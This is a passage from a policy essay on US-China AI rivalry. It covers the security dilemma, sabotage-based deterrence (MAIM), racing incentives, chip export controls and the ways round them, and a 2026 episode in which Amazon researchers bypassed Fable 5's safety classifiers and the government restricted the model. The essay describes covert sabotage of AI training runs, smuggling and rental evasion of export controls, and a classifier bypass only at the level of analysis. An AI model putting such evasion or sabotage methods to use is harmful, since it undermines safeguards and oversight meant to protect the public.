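Unlike the commitment problem, in which the two states understand each other perfectly, the *security dilemma* arises because states cannot be sure of each other's intentions. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbour cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence, so it arms too, and both end up less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who developed the idea in the 1970s, thought the problem was worst when attacking was easier than defending and the same weapons could be used for both.

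AI that finds software flaws fits the second condition almost exactly. Claude Mythos Preview helped American companies repair their systems, but finding a flaw is also the first step in exploiting it. Foreign officials cannot tell from the model whether its owners intend to repair flaws or exploit them. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and measurements of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could therefore both think they were ahead, or both think they were about to fall behind.

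Reassuring statements do little to help. Fearon showed that a statement should not change a rival's behaviour if making it involves no risk or sacrifice, because a state with aggressive plans would say the same thing. A promise to use AI only for defence is a statement of this kind. A government would learn more from an action that an aggressive rival would be very reluctant to take, such as letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

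This need not contradict the race model, where knowledge makes things worse, because the two are about different facts. A rival may cut corners if it learns how capable your best AI is, but it may calm down if it sees what your data centres are doing. However, an inspector who checks the data centres will probably also learn something about how capable the AI is.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that mutual fear could keep the peace. In its account, no great power would let a rival develop superintelligence alone, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would disable the project before it was finished, and since every government knows this, none should be willing to start one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction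 (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and holds that it already exists without a treaty.

A state trying to stop a rival's AI project would start with espionage and then turn to covert sabotage. An insider could tamper with training data, or hackers could quietly spoil a training run, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme. If that failed, the state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would be the next step, though "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that they would probably be unnecessary. The last step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, but insiders and hackers could still get in.

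To threaten sabotage, a state has to know that a dangerous project exists. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so a state can learn little from seeing a data center. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that most AI companies are nonetheless easy to spy on, since one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the office messaging program Slack would be enough. The threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections, in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory.

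That is a fair answer about whether a project exists, but a weaker one about how fast it is progressing. Even a doubling in the speed of progress can take two to three months to detect (see the previous section). If the lead were three or four months, that delay would use up most of the warning time.

States would also need to agree on what they were forbidding. The proposal focuses mainly on fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors without people, and distinguishes it from research in which AI only assists. In practice, assisted research is likely to become autonomous gradually, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to spell out their escalation ladder in advance. A rival would then know what those governments might do to it, but would still have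 to guess when.

Sabotage could also lead to war. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, although they add that Washington did risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Under the proposal, states would keep data centres away from cities and develop better cyberattacks so that nobody needs missiles. According to the proposal, saboteurs would also have cover because training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason.

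Sabotage that can pass for an accident also has drawbacks as a deterrent. A developer that attributes its failure to bad luck will try again, and one that expects sabotage may blame a foreign government for an ordinary bug.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) wrote that sabotage or a military strike could plausibly halt work in a data centre almost at once, but a year later, writing with Rendall, they said it was unclear whether cyberattacks would do so. Even successful sabotage may only cause a delay. That might be enough to keep two rivals roughly level, but a state would have to repeat the attack whenever the other side recovered.

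Surprise also makes MAIM harder to carry out. Sabotage has to happen before a training run ends, but governments usually learn about a shock when the model is finished, as most of them probably did with Mythos Preview. MAIM is therefore better suited to a huge project that takes years and that everyone expects than to the kind of shock that has occurred so far.

### Does racing pay?

Those who want the United States to race argue that it could use a lead to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues discuss the best-known version of this argument, by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The leader could slow down at the critical moment, do more work on keeping AI under control and then negotiate from a stronger position. Racing may also help safety research directly, because researchers need advanced models to study and may be able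 to use them as assistants.

The race model partly supports this, because a leader in the model that is far enough ahead takes every precaution. But that leader gets its advantage by luck. A government that wants a longer lead has to work for it, and may cut precautions or alarm its rival while doing so.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is self-defeating. They start with the payoffs as a supporter of racing might see them. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both then get 2 when they could have had 3.

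The payoff when both states race then falls from 2 to 1, because a race leaves less time for safety. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to learn from each generation of AI before a more powerful one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose much of their value if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails one. And some dangers need political solutions, which can't be sped up the way AI development can. For example, building even a perfectly obedient AI could start a war if a rival attacked to prevent its completion.

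With these payoffs, racing is still the better choice for each side whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. The argument therefore needs two more claims, both of which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make. First, a state that races makes its rival more likely to race. Second, winning may be worth less than it seems, because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, and a rival can shorten it by stealing the model's weights, copying its outputs or attacking its data centres.

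If these doubts push the value of racing alone below 3, neither side would want to race unless it expected the other to. Fearon thought two states could easily solve such a problem by talking. Much therefore depends on whether Washington and Beijing believe that winning would bring dominance. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they point out that Washington has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China, which would be odd for a state in a race.

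There is good evidence that leads are short. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety rules for an advantage that disappears so fast. These percentages are hard to convert into time, but the lags of roughly three to ten months in the previous section also suggest that leads are short. If they are, states also have less reason to fear losing a lead temporarily.

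Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States might have only a few months to work on safety, and nobody knows whether that would be enough. His critics add that he assumed China would not attack as it fell behind, and that the American government would care about safety when the time came. A lead would help a government that was ready to stop development and use the time for safety. But officials who think defeat is worse than catastrophe are unlikely to stop, an attitude Hendrycks and colleagues link to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

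### What each kind of shock should do

After a **cost shock**, the leader learns that its advantage is smaller than it believed and will shrink further. The race model implies that developers will be less cautious and that the leader will face more rivals, because more developers can afford to compete. The commitment problem gives the leader a reason to act while it still has something the follower needs. War would destroy too much, so the leader is likely to choose less destructive measures, such as tighter export controls. The pressure to act should be greatest while the gap is closing, because a leader whose rival has caught up has little left to protect. It should also depend on whether officials think the controls work. Officials who believed that DeepSeek had succeeded with hidden American chips had a better reason to tighten the rules than those who thought it no longer needed American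 chips.

A **capability shock** that puts the leader further ahead should make it easier for the leader to hold a model back for safety, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, although one company's decision is weak evidence about states. The follower now faces the commitment problem. If it expects the gap to keep growing, it has reason to steal the technology, sabotage it or spend heavily on developing its own. When the new ability is useful for attack, the security dilemma adds to this pressure, even if the leader means no harm.

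An **incident shock** gives the best chance of an agreement. In the race model, enmity (e) is the loss from a rival's victory divided by the loss from a disaster. If an accident convinces both governments that the loss from a disaster would be twice as large as they had thought, e falls by half. In the table, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 42 to 23 percent when two teams know each other's strength. Enmity falls only if both governments think the same thing could happen to them. It stays the same if one government treats the accident as proof of the other's carelessness, and rises if that government suspects a deliberate attack.

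A single event can carry more than one of these messages. If a cheap Chinese model proves good at hacking, Washington learns both that its lead is shrinking and that criminals may soon have a dangerous tool. The theories would then predict new restrictions and new talks at the same time. They also suggest that a limit on how far ahead either state may get is fragile, because whichever state becomes stronger will want to change it. A promise to warn each other about escaped AI agents should be easier to keep, since neither side gains much by breaking it when the balance of power shifts.

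## Chip export controls after a shock

The theories in the previous section suggest that a state whose lead is shrinking will tighten its export controls. Eleven weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the US government did start requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell one of its chips to China. Three months later it changed its mind, and by January 2026 it was prepared to license a chip with nearly seven times the processing power of the first. R1 explains only part of how the controls changed. Trade talks, company lobbying and, in late 2026, a scandal at Nvidia explain much of the rest.

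### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, sets performance thresholds for chips. A company must apply for a licence to export a chip above the threshold to a restricted country. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse nearly every application. Under "case-by-case review", they may approve one that meets certain conditions. The government can therefore allow or block exports of a chip by changing the review policy, without changing the threshold.

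The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800.

Manufacturers can respond to a threshold by designing a chip that falls just below it. In October 2022 the bureau restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its neighbours. In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Gregory Allen writes that officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need several years to design anything better for them. But Nvidia builds its chips with tiny fuses so that it can switch off a faulty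 part and still sell the rest. It used these fuses to slow the A100's interconnect, left the processing power unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, a similar version of the H100, needed only minor redesign. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* adds that the bureau underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

Former officials told Allen that the US government had understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not ban the A800 and H800 until October 2023. In the meantime, Nvidia reported more than $9 billion of sales to China, although some of that was for chips that few people use for AI.

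| Nvidia chip | How it differs | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 and H100 | The leading AI chips of their day | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 and H800 | Same processing power, slower connections | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | Much less processing power than the H100, but fast memory | Legal until April 2025; licences on offer again from July 2025 |
| H200 | An H100 with more and faster memory | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

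Even a well-designed control takes time to have full effect, because customers keep the chips they already own. Allen cites an estimate that the compute behind leading AI models grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that matched its rivals on the day its supply stopped would have about a fifth of their compute after one year and less than a twentieth after two. DeepSeek released V3 only 14 months after the bureau banned the H800.

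### Four ways round them

Companies can buy chips before export controls take effect. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 A100 chips by mid-2022, before any of these controls existed. Slow rule-making makes early buying easier. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, RAND, 2025) gives the example of high-bandwidth memory, the component that feeds data to an AI chip. News of a planned American ban came out in July 2024, but the ban didn't come until December. In those five months, Chinese buyers probably stockpiled enough memory to keep domestic chip production going for a while.

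Chinese firms can also buy whatever chips the rules still allow, as DeepSeek did with the H800. This reduces demand for the third route, smuggling, because few buyers will pay a smuggler for an H100 if they can legally buy something nearly as good. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but his industry sources said it was well under way by early 2024. The Information later interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each of which had evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. To deceive inspectors, some smugglers put the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China on other machines.

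SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. According to CSIS, half were H20s and the rest were split equally among A100s, H800s and H100s. If that is right, the companies relied mostly on stockpiles and permitted chips, and only the H100s, which were never legal to sell to China, suggest smuggling. The estimate came from anonymous sources, and DeepSeek has acknowledged only that it used H800s for V3.

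The fourth route is to rent chips that never enter China. Until November 2026 this was generally legal, because the Commerce Department did not count remote use as an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the department applied this view to rented computing power as well as software. The House of Representatives twice passed a bill to control remote access, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The first version stalled in the Senate, and the second met opposition from industry groups and foreign governments.

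Megaspeed, a Singapore company, later became the best-known example of both renting and suspected smuggling. It provided Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). US officials also suspected it of diverting Nvidia chips into China.

### From the diffusion rule to the H200

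The Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 cannot have caused it. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Many countries would have had a fixed allowance of total processing performance (TPP), and chips exported under ordinary licences would have counted against it. Approved data-centre companies would have received separate allowances. The rule also covered the weights of some closed models.

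In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security objected to the burden on companies and to the "second-tier status" of dozens of friendly countries, but did not mention DeepSeek. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes protests at the time from industry and American allies. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* reported that a replacement might become part of tariff negotiations.

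Lobbying and diplomacy explain the withdrawal better than R1 does. The rule dealt with smuggling and Chinese data centres abroad, so a government alarmed by R1 would have had a reason to keep it. The bureau issued guidance the same day about the risks of allowing American chips to be used to train Chinese models, but guidance is much weaker than a licence requirement.

The H20 restriction is the export control most likely to have been a response to R1. The H100 has 6.7 times the processing power of the H20, but the H20's fast memory makes it useful for running models. R1 and OpenAI's o1 do better when they spend longer on a problem, so running them takes a lot of compute. Lin and Heim argued this in February 2025 and called for controls on the H20. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. The same restriction applied to AMD's MI308 (Fortune,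 2025). Nvidia first expected to lose $5.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments, and later recorded a charge of $4.5 billion (NVIDIA, 2025).

The restriction may have had reasons other than R1. The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A policy group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* thought Tencent and DeepSeek had probably broken existing supercomputer rules. Trump also raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent on the day Nvidia received its notice, so the restriction may have been partly a move in the trade dispute. Still, the timing and the choice of chip fit the lesson Lin and Heim had drawn from R1.

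In July 2025, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant H20 licences, reversing its position from April. Nothing had happened since then to suggest that DeepSeek was less of a threat. The most likely reason for the reversal is trade bargaining. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the decision to a deal for Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed. Lobbying probably helped too, since Trump had met days earlier with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had long argued that export controls would hand the Chinese market to Huawei.

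On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), followed in January. It moved chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. An exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for chips as a result. Shipments of each product to China may not exceed half of what the company ships for use in the United States, and an American laboratory must test the chips before export.

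No AI shock explains this decision either. It came less than six weeks after Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea, and it gave Nvidia much of what it wanted. Bargaining and lobbying are both plausible explanations, and it is hard to say which mattered more. The conditions on supply and volume suggest that officials still worried about the American lead in compute, even as they gave up some of it.

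Under the January rule, a Chinese company had some chance of getting a licence to import H200s into Shenzhen, but its subsidiary in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial. The subsidiary could, however, rent H200s from another company's data centre nearby without a licence.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule to try to close this gap. An interim final rule takes effect before the public has commented on it. The clearest account is Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

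The rule still does not treat renting out a chip as an export. But anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This includes companies whose parent is headquartered there, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. The requirement applies worldwide. It also covers a data centre that bought its chips for other customers and later switches to Chinese ones.

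"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or across several working as a single system. That is roughly 760 H100s or H200s, at about 15,800 TPP each. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have far exceeded the limit, at around 32 million, but 760 such chips could repeat V3's final training run in about five months. A Chinese developer could also rent that many at each of several unconnected sites. This would be a poor way to train a large model, which needs chips that exchange data constantly, but it could work well for answering customers' questions. The threshold should therefore hinder training more than everyday use, which matches the rule's stated purpose. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes that purpose as making it harder for these companies "to train advanced SI models".

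A separate licence requirement covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The bureau considers these countries more likely than most to let chips reach prohibited buyers. Buyers headquartered in the United States do not need this licence if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says are monthly. This exemption favours American cloud companies over local ones. Stan also reports an exemption for recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence rules.

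| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | The bureau makes the rule public |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | The 90 days end for data centres that already gave significant compute to the companies covered |

A data centre that misses the February deadline may "face future export restrictions". This mostly threatens its next shipment of chips, which matters a great deal to a company that has to replace its hardware every few years, but less to one that has just finished building.

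The new rule formally abolished most of the diffusion rule, 18 months after the US government had stopped enforcing it. By then the government had partly returned to the same idea by singling out five countries, although it had earlier objected that the diffusion rule downgraded dozens of them.

A scandal explains the rule's timing better than China's progress does, even though Moonshot had released K3 in July and the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The week before the rule, Huang had resigned from Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the affair. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American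 Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

The idea for the rule was older than the scandal. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described it as long-awaited four days before the rule came out, and Congress had been working on a similar bill since 2024. China's progress may explain why officials wanted such a rule, but they could no longer delay it because of the scandal. Trade bargaining may be one reason they had waited. According to ABC News, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. But the government published the rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, so concern for good relations did not stop it this time.

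### What Chinese developers expect

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives the first indication of the rule's possible effects. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, but people familiar with the company said it expected that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas compute.

A developer that needs the same amount of compute for each new model would take twice as long to train each one if it lost half its chips. Moonshot's forecast therefore suggests that it rents roughly half of its training compute abroad, although each new model probably needs more compute than the last. Its newest model would also be older, averaging six months old with a release every 12 months, compared with three months old with a release every six. If no other Chinese developer filled the gap, this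 would add three months to China's average lag, even if each new model were as good as it would otherwise have been.

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. American safeguards against distillation helped delay it, and the company then hoped to finish by the end of the year. One source thought the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

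These forecasts came from anonymous people a week after the rule took effect, and they may overstate the damage. Moonshot's figure assumes a complete loss of overseas access, but smaller rentals remain legal and the Commerce Department may grant some licences. Still, the Business Times reported that data-centre companies in the region were already approaching American customers to replace the Chinese business they expected to lose. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip had also fallen by 7 percent since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour, though other factors may have contributed.

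### Do chip controls backfire?

Nine days after R1's release, John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that controls could end up helping China if a chip shortage led its developers to find more efficient methods. American companies with plenty of compute, he wrote, had less reason to use it carefully. DeepSeek could not just add more of the best chips, so its engineers looked for cheaper ways to train. Villasenor expected that China would eventually make leading chips of its own and combine them with these methods. He wanted the United States to stay ahead by investing rather than by trying to hinder China.

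Allen, Lin and Heim disagreed. They pointed out that every leading developer works on efficiency, because compute saved on one model can be used to build a better one. V3 fitted a trend of falling compute needs that Lin and Heim traced back 12 years. High-Flyer had also focused heavily on efficient computing before chip controls existed, because a trading firm makes money by being fast.

They also argued that chip scarcity slows research. Developers test many ideas that fail, and a company with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Allen added that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so a chip that did not go to China went to another customer, usually an American one.

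The strongest evidence for Villasenor's argument is in DeepSeek's methods. Many of them reduce communication between chips, the one thing that Nvidia had slowed down in the H800. The controls therefore probably influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on. But this doesn't show that the engineers made faster progress overall than they would have with better chips.

There is also some tension in the case against Villasenor. Lin and Heim wrote that the H800 matched the H100, whereas Liang said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. If the H800 was nearly as good, V3 shows little about how a developer copes with scarcity, but if it was much worse, V3 was impressive under pressure. Lin and Heim's remark that startups with little compute would be leading if scarcity helped is also too simple. Villasenor could reply that DeepSeek,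 unlike most startups, had enough chips to do serious research but few enough that it had to use them carefully.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. After four years of controls, the best Chinese models were still only about three months behind the American frontier on general tests. In November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. If so, this is the kind of saving that Villasenor predicted. But the claim is the company's own, and a smaller model is not necessarily cheaper to train. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was further behind the frontier than K3.1 Pro even though Amazon has enormous compute, so chips alone are not enough to reach the frontier.

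There is more evidence that compute still limits Chinese developers. Moonshot ran short of capacity when it launched K3, and it expects to release models half as often without overseas chips. Chinese companies were also paying to rent those chips, which they would be unlikely to do if having fewer chips helped them. Moonshot's use of American chips in other countries also weakens the first point in Villasenor's favour. Those chips helped it stay close to the frontier, so its success does not show what a Chinese developer could achieve if the controls worked.

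Scarcity seems to have made Chinese developers more careful with compute, but not enough to make up for the compute they lost. The November rule could be a better test, since it may reduce their access to chips much more sharply than the H20 restriction did. If Villasenor is right, their models should stay about as close to the frontier in 2027 as they were in 2026. A longer lag would support Allen, Lin and Heim, but American companies are also making distillation harder, so the two effects will be hard to tell apart.

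## Restricting access to the models themselves

Chip controls can take a year or more to affect what a rival builds. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same body of law to restrict two finished models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within hours no customer anywhere could use them. It lifted the restriction 18 days later.

### From Mythos Preview to the shutdown

The episode began in April with Claude Mythos Preview. In an Anthropic publication, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how often it and the company's previous model, Opus 4.6, could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a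 remote machine and had a working attack by morning. The company hadn't specifically trained the model to hack. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers who make their models better at programming will probably make them better at hacking too.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Anthropic therefore kept it off general sale and set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and offered up to $100 million in free use. By June several hundred organisations around the world had access, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. A group on the chat service Discord also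 had access for about two weeks without permission, the website techyes reported.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone and used classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of hacking. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explained that when the classifiers blocked a request, an older model answered it instead. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, in the hope that a user who found a way past them would reach only something harmless.

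Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that users might be able to bypass these safeguards, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Senior officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model.

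| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, with talks under way about others |

Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but became available again first. That order makes sense even if the worry was hacking, because Mythos 5 had a short list of users whom the government could check, while Fable 5 had far too many for anyone to check.

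According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier before the government lifted the directive on 30 June. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for the government's own tests.

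### When an answer counts as an export

The deemed-export rule covers foreigners inside the United States because they can take what they learn abroad. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the rule treats any "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's home country. American citizens and permanent residents are exempt.

Someone who uses Fable 5, however, doesn't learn how to make it. She receives answers, while the model's weights and source code stay on the server. In 2016, the Commerce Department said that potential access to a technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Commerce could argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release. *Harvard Law Review* doubts this because the regulations exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though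 a patient engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. That comparison is less convincing if distillation is much easier than reverse engineering, and Anthropic has often complained about distillation by foreign developers.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's authority at least plausible and suggested another legal basis for it. The regulations define technology broadly enough to include information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools, so an answer containing such information might be an export when a foreigner receives it. This would justify a ban on dangerous answers, but a ban on all answers would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

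The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the directive a week later, so a court had much less reason to decide the case. The department has not applied the same reasoning consistently since, as its November rule on overseas data centres still does not treat renting out a chip as an export.

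Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but a Canadian working in Texas has a Texan address. Many people also use a model through software their employer has built on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to look for foreign staff who might be using the models this way, even without knowing it. Anthropic would have had to rely on every business customer to check its own staff that evening. The second letter avoided the problem for Mythos 5 by exempting foreign employees of Anthropic and of approved partners.

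### What set off the directive

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and that the government acted after hearing of it, but they disagree about how much the bypass mattered.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass gave access to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) reported that Bessent told Amodei directly that he was making a bad decision. A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to the news site We Got This Covered.

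Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company's first account mentioned only the discovery of minor, known flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

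These accounts could both be true, because the National Security Agency could have confirmed that the bypass worked without asking whether a cheaper model would do the same job. Anthropic claims that Amazon's technique got through only harmless requests that the classifiers blocked as a precaution. Some outside experts also thought the government had overreacted. The privacy association IAPP reported that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists had asked it to lift the restrictions. A researcher quoted by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, had read the findings and saw only questions that "normal defenders would ask AI". The government published nothing like Anthropic's comparison with other models, which is the most useful evidence on either side because it names the models and others can repeat the test.

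The evidence that China was involved is much thinner. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. The White House did not confirm it, Sacks did not mention it in his public explanation, and Anthropic said officials had not raised China in their talks. The letter's reference to foreign military intelligence is consistent with the claim, but Commerce needed some legal ground and may have chosen the most readily available one. The way the dispute ended also points to the bypass rather than Chinese access, because a better classifier addresses Amazon's complaint but would do little about a foreign group that had obtained Mythos itself.

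A third explanation is that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive. Sacks denied any connection. The government also soon asked OpenAI to limit a release, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. The earlier quarrel may still have made each side slower to believe the other.

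Whatever the mix of motives, Fable 5 had not changed between 9 and 12 June. The US government had helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and it changed its mind about them because of one report from a trusted company.

### Review before release

The government had already begun to move away from its hands-off policy. In May, according to the James Madison Institute, a US think tank, the White House was considering letting security agencies examine new models before their public release, apparently because of Mythos Preview. The executive order that Trump issued on 2 June was milder, asking companies to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that an earlier version asked for 90 days and that lobbying shortened the period.

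On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models, called Sol, Terra and Luna. It gave them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it was doing this at the government's request and expected a wider release within weeks.

A request like this causes far less disruption than a ban three days after launch, because no customer has yet built anything on the model. It also leaves outsiders with less to challenge, since a company that agrees to wait has not received an order, whereas Anthropic's customer could take a licence requirement to court. After the Anthropic letter, a developer knew what might follow if it refused. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could extend to other developers.

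### Attackers, defenders and time

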